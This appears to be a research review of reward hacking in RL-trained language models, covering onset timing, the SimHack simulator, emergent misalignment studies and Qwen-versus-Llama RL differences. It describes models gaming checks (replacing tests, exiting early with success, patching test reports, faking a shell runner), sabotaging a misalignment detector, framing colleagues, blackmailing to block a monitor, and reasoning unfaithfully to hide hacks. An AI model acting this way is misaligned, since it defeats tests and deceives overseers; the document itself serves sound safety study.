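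The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of easier problems. Ten of ten runs hacked on one set and six of ten on the other, a difference that could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The experiment also does not show what caused the differences between seeds, because each seed changed both the problem order and the rollout sampling.

### The distribution of onset times

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ask only about timing. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks:

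$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

where H_t is the share of hacks at step t. If a run never reaches one half, they set its onset to the last step. A distribution of t₅₀ therefore can't distinguish a run that would have started just after the end from one that never would have.

Their dataset contains 325 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs use the test-replacing loophole. They define a hack more broadly than Wong and colleagues do, including failed attempts and correct solutions that come with rigged tests, so onset times from the two projects are not directly comparable.

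For the main comparison, the researchers chose eight recipes for the 4B model and ran each with ten seeds. Each recipe fixed the order of the problems, so it was the same for every seed. Even so, when cheating began varied considerably between seeds. Randomness in sampling rollouts, together with any small numerical differences between runs, is evidently enough to shift the onset.

How early the model finds a hack can also affect the outcome of a run. A hack found late has less time to spread, and it is reinforced by smaller updates because the learning rate in these runs declines towards zero.

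### Why the initial rate does not fix the onset

A model that hacks more often before training may reach the onset sooner, and an experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) supports this for a very simple hack. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, asked Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many training steps it took for the word to appear in half of the stories.

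| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

More common words generally took over sooner. Below 1% the pattern is less regular. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost the same time, while "Tuesday", half as common as "copper", took more than twice as long. Prime Intellect reports no repeated seeds, so small differences may be noise.

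The company then fixed the rewarded word as "silver" and varied how it scored the visible writing task. The onset came earliest, at step 38, when an output had to meet every requirement to earn any visible reward, which the model almost never managed. It came latest, at step 77, when the model earned partial credit for seven requirements and could improve gradually. When the model could already do the visible task perfectly, the onset came at step 47. In the all-or-nothing case and the already-perfect case, the visible reward hardly distinguished one rollout from another, so most of the learning came from the hidden reward.

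In the LeetCode runs, Deng and colleagues found that some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach the onset. The same starting policy could also have very different onsets depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. One reason a higher initial rate doesn't always lead to an earlier onset is that hacks compete with correct solutions. A hack gains most on problems the model can't solve, and an average hacking rate doesn't show which problems the hacks occur on.

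Some hacks also spread more easily than others. Deng and colleagues studied a second loophole. They prompted the model for the simplest code that passes a few visible examples, and the checker ran only those examples. At first, most outputs that passed only the examples were programs with ordinary mistakes. Outputs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. A learned habit of hard-coding works on almost any problem, whereas a mistake that happens to pass one problem's examples is of little use on others.

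### How SimHack predicts a run

SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset times without training the target model. For each problem i, it stores only three probabilities, S_i, that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, and it does not represent the network's weights. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the untrained policy, 1,024 times per problem for the test-replacing loophole.

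At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes for a group of G rollouts:

$$B_{i,t} \sim \text{Multinomial}(G, S_{i,t})$$

This is the same as rolling a three-sided weighted die G times and counting the results. It is also where chance enters the simulation. The program then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch:

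$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ∝ means the program rescales the result so that each problem's probabilities sum to one. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds to a tendency directly, so success with a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on a problem where it was almost absent.

The actual program applies this rule to log odds. If z_i holds the initial log odds of "correct" and "hack" against "other", and Δ_i holds the changes due to training, then

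$$S_{i,t} = \text{softmax}(z_i^{\text{correct}} + \Delta_{i,t}^{\text{correct}},\; z_i^{\text{hack}} + \Delta_{i,t}^{\text{hack}},\; 0)$$

All the changes start at zero. At each step the program computes an update:

$$g_t = A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t$$

The program includes this update in a running average of recent updates, multiplies that average by a factor that follows the learning rate, and adds the result to Δ. A_t and b_t play the roles of α and β. The program calculates them from the sampled rollouts, weighting each rollout by its reward relative to its group, as GRPO does. Learned coefficients determine how strongly an outcome on one problem affects each of the others.

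Log odds help explain why hacking can seem to start suddenly. If a problem starts with 20% correct outputs and 0.1% hacks, and only the log odds of hacking change, then raising them by 2 brings hacks to 0.7% of outputs, raising them by 4 brings hacks to 5%, and raising them by 7 brings hacks to 52%. When the log odds rise steadily, the share of hacks therefore barely changes for a long time, then grows to most of the outputs within a short stretch of training.

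### Better than five real runs

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all using the same recipe. They then simulated each of the eight target recipes for the 4B model 100 times. For comparison, they repeatedly split the ten real runs of each recipe in half and used one half to predict the other.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
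| Loss for predicting the earliest fifth of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation fitted to a smaller model can predict a recipe's median onset better than the recipe's own runs can, because the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, while the median of 100 simulations contains little sampling noise. The 23.5% is the typical gap between the median onsets of two groups of five runs that share a recipe. A researcher who compares two recipes with five seeds each could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the recipe.

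The gap also depended on the recipe. It was 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last and 9% when the easiest problems came first. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset, so their onset was recorded as the last step. Excluding this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

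SimHack's lead was smaller for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over. For four recipes, it predicted the earliest fifth of onsets better than five real runs did, and for three recipes it did worse.

The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the 4B model. Deng and colleagues have shown that the method transfers to another model size, problem order, group size or learning rate. However, it needs reference runs on the same problems, and the hack must already have appeared in those runs, so developers cannot use it to anticipate a loophole that no reference run has exploited.

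### Changing only the order of the problems

The researchers next used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems. They designed several orders by hand and tested the four with the most promising predictions in real RL. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. The models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before hacking began. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

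Changing only the order of the problems can therefore nearly double the time before hacking takes over. A developer could use that time to stop training before hacking takes over. The selected orders delayed hacking, but the result does not show that they would prevent it in a longer run.

Runs that started with the easiest problems began hacking earlier than runs that used many of the other orders. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking, but they replaced many of the hard problems, while the easy-first order only moved them to the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions then become scarce late in training, so fewer of them compete with a hack once the model has found it.

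More rollouts per problem also led to earlier hacking. In the key-and-hammer game, smaller groups helped models learn a rare action, but there the total number of attempts was fixed. Here each step always used 16 problems, so raising the group size from 16 to 64 quadrupled the attempts per step. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack in a step rises from 23% to 64%.

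### Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and the prompts contain hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under many versions of RL. They learned to hack readily only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

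The group then used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen hacked in less than 5%. The two models had similar ability to find exploits but differed in how readily they used them on unfamiliar problems.

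EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why its Qwen models were so slow to hack under RL, but the comparison between model families comes from fine-tuning, and the group had not yet run the same RL experiment on GPT-OSS. Qwen 3 models also can't be resistant to hacking in general, because Qwen3-4B learned to replace the LeetCode tests in every run on the standard problems.

The design of the loopholes may explain much of the contrast. In the LeetCode environment, one trick works on every problem, so each success makes the next more likely. The key-and-hammer game was similar, in that one routine covered all the rules. In the environment with 26 types of exploit, success with one type helps with another only if the model learns something more general, such as a tendency to look for flaws in the checker.

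The training before RL can matter too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several Qwen models on synthetic solutions, then trained them with RL on number puzzles where a model could override the checker. They tested for hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate there was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after RL. The rates differed substantially between models given the same training, so a result from one starting checkpoint is weak evidence about another, even within the Qwen series.

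## Reward hacking with and without broader misalignment

Some models that learn to cheat on coding tests also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. Others cheat just as often but otherwise act much as they did before. The reward covers only the coding tasks, so it is compatible with both results.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears on unrelated tasks after training on a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to make models write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Later studies tested whether RL on hackable tasks has the same effect, with conflicting results.

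### Anthropic's original experiment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding environments that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. A program could pass the tests without solving the task by exiting with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".

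The model learned about the tricks either from its instructions (the prompted setting) or from earlier training on synthetic documents that discussed them, such as invented articles and research papers. The researchers then measured misalignment with six tests unrelated to the training tasks.

According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to hack. The resulting behaviours included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues, according to the researchers quoted in CyberScoop. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment when the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself.

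*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), which reports a later version of the experiment, lists three measures that worked in the original experiment: preventing the hacking, varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. The safety training has to be varied because, according to The Decoder, the standard kind left the model well behaved in chat but still misaligned in programming.

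In inoculation prompting, Anthropic researchers train a model with prompts that explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, then test it with ordinary prompts. In the hacking experiment, training with a prompt that described hacking as acceptable did not stop the hacking, but it largely stopped the misalignment from spreading. Training with prompts that strictly forbade hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. The same hacks and reward could therefore produce quite different models, depending on a few words in the prompt.

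### The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Anthropic's model and training pipeline are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, and trained them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The tasks were competition programming problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. The same three tricks worked on every problem.

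In the prompted setting, the instructions described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack at most of the KL penalties the researchers tried. In the other setting, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, then went through a short stage of instruction tuning and RL with no mention of the tricks. Across two RL seeds per model, both Olmo models learned to hack every time, and neither GPT-OSS model ever did.

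The researchers kept four of Anthropic's six tests. They dropped one because open models often replied that they had no goals, which the original judge counted as misaligned, and another because most open models couldn't decode the simple cipher it used. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes versions of the two most revealing tests. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that can win a larger role by inventing a legal violation by a human manager. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to install a system that detects misalignment, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation.

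The table shows the share of misaligned responses for the four runs that learned reward hacking from documents. The last two columns cover direct questions about alignment and the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues.

| Run | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Alignment questions | Betley questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
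| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

If each of the first two tests used 100 samples, as Jose and Stastny's versions do, sampling noise would produce a gap as large as the one between 65% and 39% less than one time in 1,000. The other gaps between seeds on these two tests could all be noise. So there is good evidence that the two 7B models differed in how readily they framed a colleague, but only weak evidence that one seed favoured framing and the other disrupting the monitor. The researchers also picked each checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked, so some of the difference may come from how long each run had trained.

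The overall scores barely show this difference. Golechha and colleagues report 12.8% and 10.0% for the two 7B runs, and 6.3% and 5.7% for the 32B runs. These figures match the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two discarded tests apparently count as zeros. Averaging only the other four tests would give about 19% and 15% for the 7B runs.

To find out how much of the misalignment came from hacking, the researchers repeated the RL with the loopholes closed. The 32B model was clearly more misaligned overall when it had learned to hack than it was after these runs. The evidence for the 7B model was weaker, because it became slightly more misaligned even with the loopholes closed. The documents alone had already raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, but not in the two smaller models.

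Because of a configuration error, another set of runs combined the documents with the prompts describing the tricks. This time all four models learned to hack. The two Olmo 7B runs framed a colleague in 44% and 71% of cases, about as far apart as before. GPT-OSS 120B ended up less misaligned overall than its comparison models. Golechha and colleagues conclude that they could produce hacking consistently but emergent misalignment only inconsistently.

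### The KL penalty and the model's written reasoning

Two runs of Olmo 32B in the prompted setting differed only in their KL penalty, with coefficients of 0 and 0.02. Both learned to hack at similar rates. The model trained without the penalty usually wrote about the hack before using it, while the one trained with the penalty often wrote what looked like an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted a hack. The researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match the output. They don't claim that the penalty caused the difference, since they had not repeated the comparison with more seeds.

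They did so in a follow-up for UK AISI in June 2026. With everything else held constant, three seeds of Olmo 32B showed the same pattern. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B with one seed. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

The likely explanation is that honest-looking reasoning and open discussion of a hack earn the same reward. Only the submitted program has to pass the tests, and these hacks are simple enough to use without writing about them first. The KL penalty favors whichever kind of reasoning is closer to the reference model's, because its term β log(π/π_ref) applies to every token, including those in the reasoning.

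Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the starting model would begin to discuss a hack with probability 0.001, and the trained model does so with probability 0.5. With β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × log(500), or about 0.12. This is small compared with the 4 points for passing the tests, but discussing the hack earns no reward. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty and keep its full reward by reasoning as the starting model did. In the actual runs, the penalty made up only 2–3% of the training loss.

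Two further experiments support this account. Applying the penalty to the submitted code but not the reasoning roughly halved the unfaithfulness. Keeping the full penalty but subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning made nearly all the reasoning faithful. Since the first change did not eliminate the unfaithfulness, the penalty on reasoning is probably not the whole cause.

The models that reasoned openly about their hacks had about three times the misalignment rate of those that did not. This was true both without a KL penalty and with the KL penalty plus a penalty for unfaithful reasoning, so the unfaithful model's lower rate was not simply due to the KL penalty keeping it close to its starting point. A model that writes about cheating may learn something more general about its own character. Alternatively, the tests may miss misalignment that a model doesn't write down, a limitation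 the researchers acknowledged in their first study.

The smaller Olmo model does not show the same link. In the first study, the penalty also made its reasoning less faithful, but its overall misalignment was 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

### Frequent hacking without emergent misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no documents or hints about hacks. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a wide range of coding environments with no KL penalty. Some tasks involved fixing bugs in real software, and others involved writing a new version of an existing library while the original was still accessible. They designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would always work. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success.

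Both models learned to hack often. GPT-OSS frequently wrote something like "let's cheat" first, whereas Kimi never announced it. They also cheated more than before in unfamiliar environments, including one that let them cheat against a chess engine. But they often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one.

Misalignment was close to zero before and after RL on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. On the Betley questions, misalignment rates were around 1%. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference between the trained and untrained models.

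The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt describing hacking as profoundly unsafe and a clear sign of a misaligned model. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered. The test results hardly changed, and the models never mentioned the new prompt in the transcripts the researchers read.

Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code did make both models emergently misaligned, so they were capable of the broader change that this RL training did not cause. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They caution that Kimi was harder to train, that GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a few outputs near the end (they discarded that part of the run), and that they may have tried too few seeds.

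Reward hacking can also generalise into behaviour that is broader than a collection of tricks but falls short of a malicious character. OpenAI researchers call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Anthropic seems to have produced such a model by training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large, varied set of real hacks. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, the model pursued reward on the task at hand even when this required harmful or deceptive actions. When no reward or grading was apparent, it appeared aligned and showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment.

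### Models trained to follow a constitution

Developers often train a model to follow written principles before later stages of RL, which is called character training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this protects a model when RL rewards breaking the principles. They taught GPT-OSS 20B a short constitution with rules to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation, and two easily tracked preferences, one for America and one for a list of six cheeses. Different versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the same rules.

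The researchers then ran RL on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, three times for each model. They measured hacking with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original GPT-OSS 20B's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. A model that had learned its rules simply as assigned rules ended at 52%, and one whose constitution grounded the rules in American interests ended at 13%. Even the gap between those two models was within the variation between repeated runs.

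Character training did not prevent the hacking, but the hacking did not lead to emergent misalignment. On the Betley questions, at most one answer in 200 was egregiously misaligned after any of the runs. There were smaller changes elsewhere. In a test of honesty under pressure, the assigned-rules model lied on 29.4% of questions, up from 18.6% before RL. However, a single run on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with no deliberate loopholes, also raised its rate to 25.2%, so much of the increase may be unrelated to hacking.

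The cheese preference is an unusually clear example of two runs with the same recipe differing in something the reward ignores. Two of the assigned-rules model's three runs produced usable results. The model still chose the listed cheese on 99.7% of questions (359 of 360) after one of these runs, but on only 46.4% after the other.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, the character-trained models complied nearly as often as the original model, but they more often argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was small. They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model, which often gave no justification.

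### Comparing the explanations

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described possible hacks. They ran each condition four or five times, which makes their study especially useful for comparing runs of the same setup. Only the runs that learned to hack became more misaligned.

| Study | Models | Source of information about hacks | Tasks | Emergent misalignment after hacking |
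|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Private Anthropic model | Documents or prompt | Anthropic's own coding environments | Strong, on all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents, prompt or both | Competition problems, three hacks | Uneven, mostly on two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, with or without documents | Problems with incorrect tests | Clear |
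| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | None | Varied coding tasks, many hacks | Almost none |
| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | None | Some of the same varied tasks | Almost none |

The results conflict less when compared on the same model. Golechha and colleagues found little increase in misalignment in GPT-OSS 120B when the prompt described the hacks, and a decrease when they combined the prompt with documents. Yudelson and Ivanov's result for this model is therefore not very surprising. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the choice of model is the main explanation, because supervised fine-tuning could make both of their models misaligned. But RL trains on the model's own outputs, so a model could become misaligned through supervised fine-tuning and not through RL.

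AISI's prompted runs come closest to isolating the model's effect, since all four models faced the same tasks and hints. The runs support the idea that the model matters, but they don't show why, because the models differed in size, pretraining data and how much assistant training they had already had.

Training on documents about hacking is not necessary for emergent misalignment, since Anthropic's model and Llama both became misaligned with only a prompt, but it can change how strong the misalignment is. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests, then ran the same RL. They expected the documents to protect the model, but the four resulting models scored higher on a combined measure of misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than the five that had learned to hack without documents (0.25 to 0.36; p = 0.008).

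The documents had already raised the Monitor Disruption score before RL, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. In another experiment, they used documents that linked hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After RL, the model gave consequentialist answers much more often, while RL without those documents had no meaningful effect on its ethics. A model's existing associations with hacking therefore partly determine what else it learns when it learns to hack.

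AISI's comparison between documents and prompts is less controlled. The researchers changed the RL settings for the document runs to encourage exploration, and they started the Olmo document runs from earlier checkpoints.

**Permission to hack.** When Jose and Stastny trained models with a prompt that called hacking acceptable, the models still learned to hack but were about as well behaved as models that never learned to hack. This agrees with Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues tried several such prompts on Olmo 7B and saw no clear benefit, but they ran each prompt only once, in a setting where misalignment was low to begin with.

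Whether the prompts forbade hacking could also explain part of Yudelson and Ivanov's result. AISI's prompts told the models not to use the hacks, so every hack broke an explicit instruction, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov initially gave their models no such instruction. They later tried forbidding hacking, but this is only a weak test of the explanation because it lasted about 50 steps and began when the model was already well practised at hacking.

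Golechha and colleagues suggest that more varied hacks should lead to more misalignment, because a model can memorise three simple tricks without changing in any deeper way. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite, that repeating a few tricks teaches a model to see itself as a cheat, while learning many different ones teaches it a set of separate skills. Their results and the Opus experiment fit this second idea better. However, they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, which produced strong misalignment. None of these studies changed only the variety of hacks.

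AISI's follow-up varied only the KL penalty, so the penalty's effect on Olmo 32B's written reasoning is among the better-supported results. The penalty can't explain the lack of misalignment in Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which were trained without one. GPT-OSS, one of those models, also discussed its cheating openly, and in Olmo 32B such openness was associated with more misalignment.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the researchers using different tests. In AISI's prompted runs, GPT-OSS 20B was misaligned in 18% of Monitor Disruption cases but in only 1.3% of answers to the Betley questions. Khursheed and colleagues' figure of 0.5% comes from the Betley questions, and they did not run Monitor Disruption, so the two results for this model are compatible. If AISI had asked only the Betley questions, even its most misaligned Olmo models would have seemed nearly harmless.

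Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the judge. Golechha and colleagues checked the original judges on open models and found that they could count confused or garbled text as misaligned. They replaced these judges with a single, stricter one and compared the old and new verdicts for an untrained Olmo 32B. Yudelson and Ivanov used a different judge, but their misalignment rates were so low on every test that a stricter or more lenient judge would probably not change the conclusion. The choice of judge also can't explain the gap between the two Olmo 7B seeds, because the same judge scored both.

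With only a few runs, chance can hide an effect. Jose and Stastny's closest runs scored 0.36 without documents and 0.37 with them, so a researcher who trained only those two would have found no effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the near-absence of misalignment in Khursheed and colleagues' models. Eight of their nine basic hacking runs produced usable results, and if each had had an even chance of becoming misaligned, the probability of all eight avoiding it would have been only 0.4%.

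Emergent misalignment may also occur less often than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says there were several failed, unpublished attempts to produce it by using RL to teach models to hack, some of them before Anthropic's paper came out.

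## Qwen, Llama and OLMo trained with the same rewards

Nobody has isolated the reason Olmo and GPT-OSS models reacted differently to the same hackable tasks, but a similar difference in mathematical reasoning is better understood. Alibaba's Qwen models often improve a great deal under RL, while Meta's Llama models of the same size improve much less with the same recipe. To find out why, researchers altered Llama before RL and checked whether it then learned as Qwen does.

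### Four habits in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for correct formatting. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

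The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count four of them in the written reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or aiming for a useful intermediate number
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did. During RL, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely showed any of the habits. Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but, despite its size, less often than the 3B Qwen model, and it rarely backtracked.

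Comparing two model families can't show that the habits caused the difference, so Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before running the same RL. They used 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had told to use particular habits. They call this initial fine-tuning "priming".

| What Llama imitated before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large gains, up to Qwen's level or beyond |
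| Solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same length | About 30–35% |

The placeholder result rules out longer answers as the explanation. The wrong-answer result makes it unlikely that Llama improved by copying Claude's arithmetic. RL can sort right answers from wrong ones by itself, but backtracking, like the hammer in the puzzle game, has to appear in some rollouts before RL can reinforce it. When the researchers primed Qwen with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring these habits and, as expected, learned less well.

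Priming also affected which habits survived. When the researchers primed Llama with all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when they paired backtracking with only one of the weakened habits, that habit persisted. The reward and the game were the same, so whether a habit survived depended on which other habits the model started with.

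The paper doesn't mention repeating the runs with different random seeds, so the exact scores may be partly due to chance. But chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, since several priming sets with the habits led to large gains and both sets without them did not.

Because the priming examples came from the game, Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They used Qwen2.5-32B to search a collection of mathematical web pages for the four habits and found that they were rare. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the habits and one from pages that showed almost none. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown when it trained on the first set before RL, but improved little when it trained on the second. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten every page as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and for the first set its instructions explicitly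 asked for the habits, so the sets differed in more than their source pages.

### Retraining Llama on mathematics

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, made a much larger change to Llama. They first ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same mathematics problems and settings. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama typically gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely rose, and its GSM8K score fell.

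The researchers then put Llama through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning that usually uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. In each initial test, they trained it on 20 billion tokens and then repeated the RL. RL produced large gains after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of refined mathematical web pages. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, another collection of mathematical web pages, the gains were small and the endless repetition returned.

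Adding worked solutions with long reasoning raised Llama's scores further but made RL unstable, with scores suddenly dropping while answers grew rapidly. A different prompt template slowed the growth in length, and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, kept the scores improving for 400 steps. RL settings that suit one checkpoint can therefore make another look untrainable.

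For the final models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. They then split it into three branches and trained each on another 20 billion tokens, with long reasoning, short solutions or a mixture of the two. The table shows the 3B models' average score on four mathematics benchmarks before RL and how they compared with Qwen2.5-3B after RL.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before RL | After RL |
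|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6% | Well below Qwen |
| Long reasoning | 23.5% | On par with Qwen |
| Short solutions | 25.5% | Slightly below Qwen |
| Mixture | 27.3% | Slightly below Qwen |

The best branch thus closed essentially the whole gap, although the main text gives only training curves, not a percentage. That branch also had the lowest score of the three before RL. In another test, checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. A checkpoint's benchmark score can therefore leave out much of what determines how well it learns from RL.

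Mid-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so if Llama's architecture had prevented it from learning, more text should not have helped. Wang and colleagues have therefore ruled out architecture as a fixed barrier, at least at this size and on these tasks. It is less clear whether architecture contributes to the original gap. The retrained Llama received about 220 billion extra tokens and Qwen received none, so better data could have made up for a weakness with some other cause. The long-reasoning branch also trained partly on text generated by DeepSeek's reasoning models, and the original Qwen may have acquired its abilities in a different way. Alibaba and Meta have not published their full pretraining data, so outsiders cannot compare the two directly the way Zhao and colleagues could with their own small models.

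### Solving the same problems less reliably

Researchers sometimes call a model "RL-friendly" if it gains a lot from RL. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) compares Qwen with an OctoThinker model, which it treats as less RL-friendly. It examines whether the models can solve different problems or whether one solves the same problems more reliably.

Qwen's advantage over OctoThinker came mostly from solving the same problems more reliably. On most of the problems that both models solved at least once, Qwen succeeded in a larger share of its attempts. These shared problems made up 90.9% of those OctoThinker could solve and 71.4% of those Qwen could solve, so Qwen could solve about 27% more problems in total.

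This matters because RL needs groups that mix successes and failures. If one model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, a group of 16 rollouts is mixed more than 99% of the time for the first but only 28% of the time for the second. Both models can solve the problem, but the second gets far fewer useful updates from it. Reliability is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the two models in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment started with similar accuracy and still learned very differently.

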